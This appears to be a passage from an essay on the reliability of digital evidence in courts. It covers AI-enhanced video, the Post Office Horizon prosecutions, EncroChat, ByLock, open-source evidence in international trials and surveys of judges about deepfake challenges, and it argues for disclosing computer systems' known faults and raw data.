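An analyst can add pixels to an image without making it misleading. *Nearest neighbour*, an enlargement method that forensic analysts accept, gives each new pixel the value of the closest original one. The result is blocky, but another analyst can reproduce it exactly. An AI enhancer instead fills the gaps with detail that resembles its training data. If four grey pixels might be a phone or a gun, the software may draw a clean edge that makes them look like one or the other, and a juror can't tell which edges the camera recorded.

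Washington courts require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, the judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the tool, and that its popularity among filmmakers didn't matter. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes his fear of "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and of a long dispute about a process that nobody could review. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received a life sentence (Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder*).

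The defence had disclosed its use of AI, but the method was still opaque and could not be tested. A content credential could have accurately recorded the edit, but it would not have shown whether the added detail was true. The defence's other expert could still use the original video, so excluding the enhanced version harmed Puloka's case less than it would have if the original had been lost.

Access to the sources can also help AI-assisted material get admitted. Merminod and colleagues describe *Breton v Ministry of Health and Social Services*, in which Quebec's access-to-information commission acknowledged that AI-generated evidence can mislead but still admitted some AI-generated documents, partly because the source documents supported them.

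### The Post Office's faulty accounts

The Post Office Horizon prosecutions are a clear warning about computer records. From 1999, the British Post Office required its branch operators to use Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money from the operator and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

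A fault that came to light in 2015 made Horizon show a loss that hadn't happened. An operator in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't respond as expected, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case, more than 500 claimants finally had the Horizon system examined in detail. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that its original version had not been "remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the operator knowing. The evidence included Fujitsu's records of known errors.

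The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. The judges found that the Post Office knew of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and failed to investigate or disclose them properly. It had treated shortfalls shown by Horizon as real losses, which in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to take their own lives.

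A hash of the Dalmellington accounts would have shown that the false £24,000 had not been altered, and a digital signature would have proved that Horizon produced it. The defendants needed the list of known errors, the detailed transaction data behind each shortfall and the log of remote access, all of which the Post Office or Fujitsu controlled. With those records, an independent accountant could have compared each entry with actual cash deliveries.

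A processing log for an AI system serves the same purpose. The warehouse team used its log to trace a false sentence to an outdated transcript, but the people accused in the Horizon cases had no way to trace a false total to a repeated keystroke.

### Secret methods and missing raw data

EncroChat sold encrypted phones, many of them to criminals. In spring 2020, French police put software on the phones that copied users' messages, then shared the material with other countries. Europol counted 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023. Defendants argued that the operation was unlawful and that they could not test the messages' reliability, because France had classified the technical details as a defence secret.

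English courts dealt mainly with the first argument. English law generally bars parties from using intercepted communications as evidence but allows messages copied from storage under the right kind of warrant. In *R v A, B, D & C* (2021), the Court of Appeal held that the French software had copied stored messages, so prosecutors could use them. The court was ruling on how the law classified the operation, not on whether every message was complete or whether police had linked it to the right person.

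In 2022, France's Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy rules. Later that year, the country's highest criminal court required prosecutors in such cases to supply a certificate from a responsible official that the results were genuine, which did not have to reveal the method. In April 2024, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a criminal court must disregard evidence that the defendant can't comment on effectively and that is likely to have a dominant influence on the findings of fact.

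These decisions don't show the EncroChat messages were false. Police sometimes seized the phones themselves, found the drugs mentioned in the messages, or matched a user's selfies and travel to a suspect. Such evidence can corroborate messages even if the software remains secret. It is less helpful to a defendant who says an exculpatory reply is missing. A judge could let an independent expert examine the software confidentially, and police could hash each batch of messages as it arrives.

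In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a teacher whom Turkish courts had sentenced to more than six years in prison for belonging to the organization that the government blames for the 2016 coup attempt. The conviction depended decisively on evidence that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The courts treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership. The Turkish intelligence agency had obtained ByLock's server data and identified tens of thousands of alleged users.

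Yalçınkaya asked for the raw data about him and for an independent examination. The Turkish courts did not give him the data and did not properly explain why they withheld it. In September 2023, the European court's Grand Chamber found that his trial had been unfair and that the Turkish courts had interpreted the offence too broadly by presuming criminal intent from use of the app. The judges noted that the usual safeguards for seized digital evidence had not covered the period before the intelligence agency gave the data to prosecutors in December 2016. A hash made that day could not show whether the data had been altered earlier. The judges did not find that the data about him were false.

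In December 2017, Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that 11,480 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to ByLock. Lawyers and independent computer experts had helped show that hidden code in unrelated apps connected people's phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. The records of those connections were accurate, but the inference that the owners had used ByLock was wrong. Only someone with the detailed connection data and permission to examine it could discover this.

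### Open-source evidence in international cases

Open-source material has featured prominently in several international cases, but those cases reached different stages, so they don't all offer the same evidence of how well it withstands a challenge.

| Case | Stage it reached | What the judges had to be satisfied of |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Werfalli | Arrest warrants | Reasonable grounds to believe that he had committed the crimes |
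| Al Mahdi | Conviction after a guilty plea | Guilt, with evidence that supported the plea |
| Yekatom and Ngaïssona | Conviction after a contested trial | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
| MH17 | Convictions in the defendants' absence | Lawful and convincing proof of guilt |

In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The warrant relied heavily on videos, some from social media, that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to do so. It covered seven incidents with 33 victims, and a second warrant in 2018 added ten killings. Investigators outside the court worked out where some of the videos were filmed.

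The warrants showed that social-media videos could help to justify an arrest, but not whether the videos would withstand a defence challenge at trial, because judges decide on a warrant without hearing from the suspect. Gunmen killed Al-Werfalli in 2021, so no defence lawyer questioned the footage in The Hague.

The defendant in the *Al Mahdi* case, Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, did reach court, but he pleaded guilty to directing attacks on ten religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012. Prosecutors combined videos of the destruction with before-and-after satellite images on an interactive map. The judges still had to check that the evidence supported his plea, and in 2016 they sentenced him to nine years. It was good evidence that the buildings fell when and where prosecutors alleged, but Al Mahdi had no reason to contest how it was produced.

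The trial of Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona tested digital evidence more severely because both men contested the charges. They had led militias in the Central African Republic's conflict of 2013 and 2014. Their trial began in 2021, and the evidence included videos, phone records and social-media material as well as testimony from many witnesses. In July 2025, the court convicted both men of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and sentenced Yekatom to 15 years and Ngaïssona to 12. It acquitted Yekatom of using child soldiers and Ngaïssona of rape.

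When a case includes so much evidence, a conviction does not show that the judges trusted every video or post. Social-media material, unlike most videos of explosions, also requires proof of who was using the account. A platform's confirmation that the account sent a message does not prove this, and hashes don't help. Phone numbers, private details in the messages and people who know the user may help.

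The Dutch trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 is the best example of open-source evidence working as part of a larger case. A missile shot down the aircraft over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022, a court in The Hague convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov, who was the only defendant with lawyers in court.

Photographs and videos showed a Buk missile launcher on roads in the area before and after the crash. Prosecutors also had intercepted phone calls, data from phone masts, satellite images and missile fragments. Russia's defence ministry claimed in 2018 that videos of the launcher were fake. Anyone defending that claim would have had to explain why images from different people fitted a single route and matched the movements of the phones. The judges found the images reliable, but they acquitted Pulatov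 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he contributed to the launch.

The defence could test the investigators' work on the images, but three defendants offered no challenge, so the case only partly shows how such methods perform against full opposition. It also predates convincing video generators. The comparison with phone-mast data would still be useful today, because even a forger who can create a picture of a launcher would struggle to alter a phone company's old records.

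### Which safeguard would have helped

The four safeguards in the table protect against different failures. A signature or hash would have helped in several of these disputes, but disclosing the method mattered more when the evidence came from a computer system.

| Case | Signature at capture | Early hash | Open-source verification | Disclosure of files or methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendones | Little, as its absence proves nothing | No | Some, such as finding the real Haas | Yes, the original files |
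| Medow | Yes, with a key outside police control | Yes, with an outside timestamp | Little | Yes, the cameras' logs |
| Lee | Yes, if the camera's files survived | Yes, on the co-owner's clips | Little | Yes, the unjoined clips |
| M.S. | Yes, if the hacker's clips kept it | Only if somebody made it before the theft | Little | Yes, the seized cameras and computers |
| Puloka | No, as the original was not in dispute | No | No | Only if the software was testable |
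| Horizon | No | No | No | Yes, the known errors and transaction data |
| EncroChat | Little | Yes, on each batch | Little | Yes, at least to an independent expert |
| ByLock | Little | Yes, when the agency got the data | No | Yes, the raw data and connection records |

Disclosure looks effective in the table partly because several of these disputes became known through lawsuits about withheld information. A collection of cases about reposted war footage would show more benefit from open-source verification. The table is still a reason for courts not to spend all their effort on detecting fakes, because even a perfect deepfake detector would not have helped the Horizon defendants.

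### What 931 federal judges reported

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked federal trial judges about deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen a party challenge a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The survey did not establish how many of these items were fake.

Ten of the 15 judges had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges, nine had seen challenges only in civil cases.

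The four cases the researchers could trace show how little we can learn from such a count. In one, the expert report calling a video fake arrived too late for the court to consider. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip, which was not a deepfake. In a third, the researchers found no mention of a dispute in the court's records.

The fourth was much more serious. An informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason, and no judge ruled on the evidence. The details emerged in open court only when another judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

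Experience also seemed to affect judges' views on reform. Five of the 15 judges who had met a challenge wanted to change the rules on authenticity, compared with 55% of those who had not. Fifteen judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that some found the existing rules adequate when a challenge arose.

The survey has other limits. Fewer than half of the judges replied, and those who had encountered a deepfake may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they were busier. The survey excluded state courts, which handle most American family and housing disputes and heard both *Mendones* and *Matter of M.S.* It closed on 30 January 2026, so it does not reflect almost a year of further improvement in forgery tools.

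Other disputes never reach a public trial because the parties settle. *The End of Reality?* (Kellner, 2025) lists *Huang v. Tesla*, a case over a fatal crash in which Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, could be a deepfake. Tesla settled in April 2024, before a jury could hear the case. It also lists *United States v. Reffitt*, in which the defence suggested that the prosecution's evidence could be fake. A jury convicted Guy Reffitt over his part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

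### Counting challenges to recordings by ordinary people

Researchers on Swansea University's TRUE project are studying trust in *user-generated evidence*, meaning recordings that ordinary people make, usually on their phones. They analyse how courts have dealt with it, including whether a party challenged it, on what grounds and how the judges responded. This is more informative than counting proven deepfakes, because a lawyer may accept that a video is real and still argue that the caption gives the wrong date, that the clip leaves something out, or that nobody knows who filmed it.

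Yvonne McDermott Rees, the project's leader, points out in *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Asymmetrical Haircuts, that manipulation "has always been around". In the cases above, for example, the disputed second in *Lee* and the emoji in *Rossbach* didn't require generative AI.

Even a careful collection of judgments contains only the challenges that judges wrote about. If the parties agree to leave out a doubtful video, the judgment may never mention it. The International Criminal Court's judgments also don't necessarily discuss every item the judges admitted. A low rate of successful challenges could therefore mean that the evidence was sound, that lawyers chose the wrong objections, or that the weakest items had already been left out.

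The project also uses mock juries, in which members of the public consider evidence from an invented trial and discuss a verdict. Researchers can listen to these discussions, whereas real juries in Britain deliberate in secret. They can also find out whether jurors trust a video because an expert verified it, because it looks convincing, or because it fits the rest of the story.

Mock juries are a good way to study the liar's dividend. Researchers could show every jury the same genuine video and have a lawyer call it a deepfake in half of the trials. If the juries that heard the accusation trusted the video less, the accusation alone would have caused the difference. But mock jurors know nobody will go to prison, and they usually hear far less evidence than a real jury. Such studies can show how people reason about a suspected fake, but they can't measure how many fakes reach real courts.

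### Why courts have found so few deepfakes

Perhaps few people submit faked videos to courts. A person who does so risks prison, must keep the story consistent with everyone else's evidence, and may have to answer questions under oath. Lying about a genuine video is easier, and falsely captioned footage or selective clips can mislead a court without leaving any trace of AI.

Another possibility is that courts miss convincing fakes. The Mendones videos had a lifeless face and a looping picture, and crude fakes like these are easier to notice. The number of challenges doesn't show how many fakes went unnoticed. If judges heard 25 challenges, all of them justified, parties might have submitted 30 fakes, most of which were challenged, or 500, of which one in 20 was. The uncertainty is greater if some of the challenges were unjustified.

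A court system could learn more by auditing 300 randomly chosen video exhibits from closed cases. It would obtain the original files and have experts examine them, whether or not anyone had objected. If reliable examiners found no fakes, the true rate would probably be below 1%. That would be much better evidence than the absence of complaints, although the examiners might also miss the best fakes.

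Rarity is the more plausible explanation for most of the survey period. Convincing fake video was fairly hard to make in 2024, and most exhibits come with a witness to question or a device to examine. This inference is much weaker for 2026. The informant's false recording also shows that a fake can do serious harm before any judge has to rule on it.

The Horizon scandal is another reason to be careful with low counts. The Post Office was prosecuting people from about 2000, but no court found Horizon unreliable until 2019. If surveyed in 2005, almost all criminal judges would have reported no proven faults in Horizon, even though innocent people were already going to prison. Courts usually recognize a type of bad evidence only after somebody has had the money and access to investigate it.

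Faulty or misinterpreted computer records have nevertheless caused far more documented harm than the deepfakes that courts have identified, though deepfakes are much newer. Such records contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions in Britain and wrongly linked more than 11,000 phone numbers to a banned organization in Türkiye. Horizon, the system behind the British convictions, had official backing and produced the same kind of error in many branches, whereas most forgeries affect one case. An AI transcription or summarizing system used by a whole police force would also have official backing and could repeat the same kind of error across many cases.

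This history supports requiring a party that relies on a computer system to disclose the system's known faults, its raw data and enough of its method for an expert to test. Courts can require this without knowing how common deepfakes are. Disclosure would also help against forgers, since the parties in *Lee*, *Mendones* and the British custody case most needed the original files and the people who had handled them.
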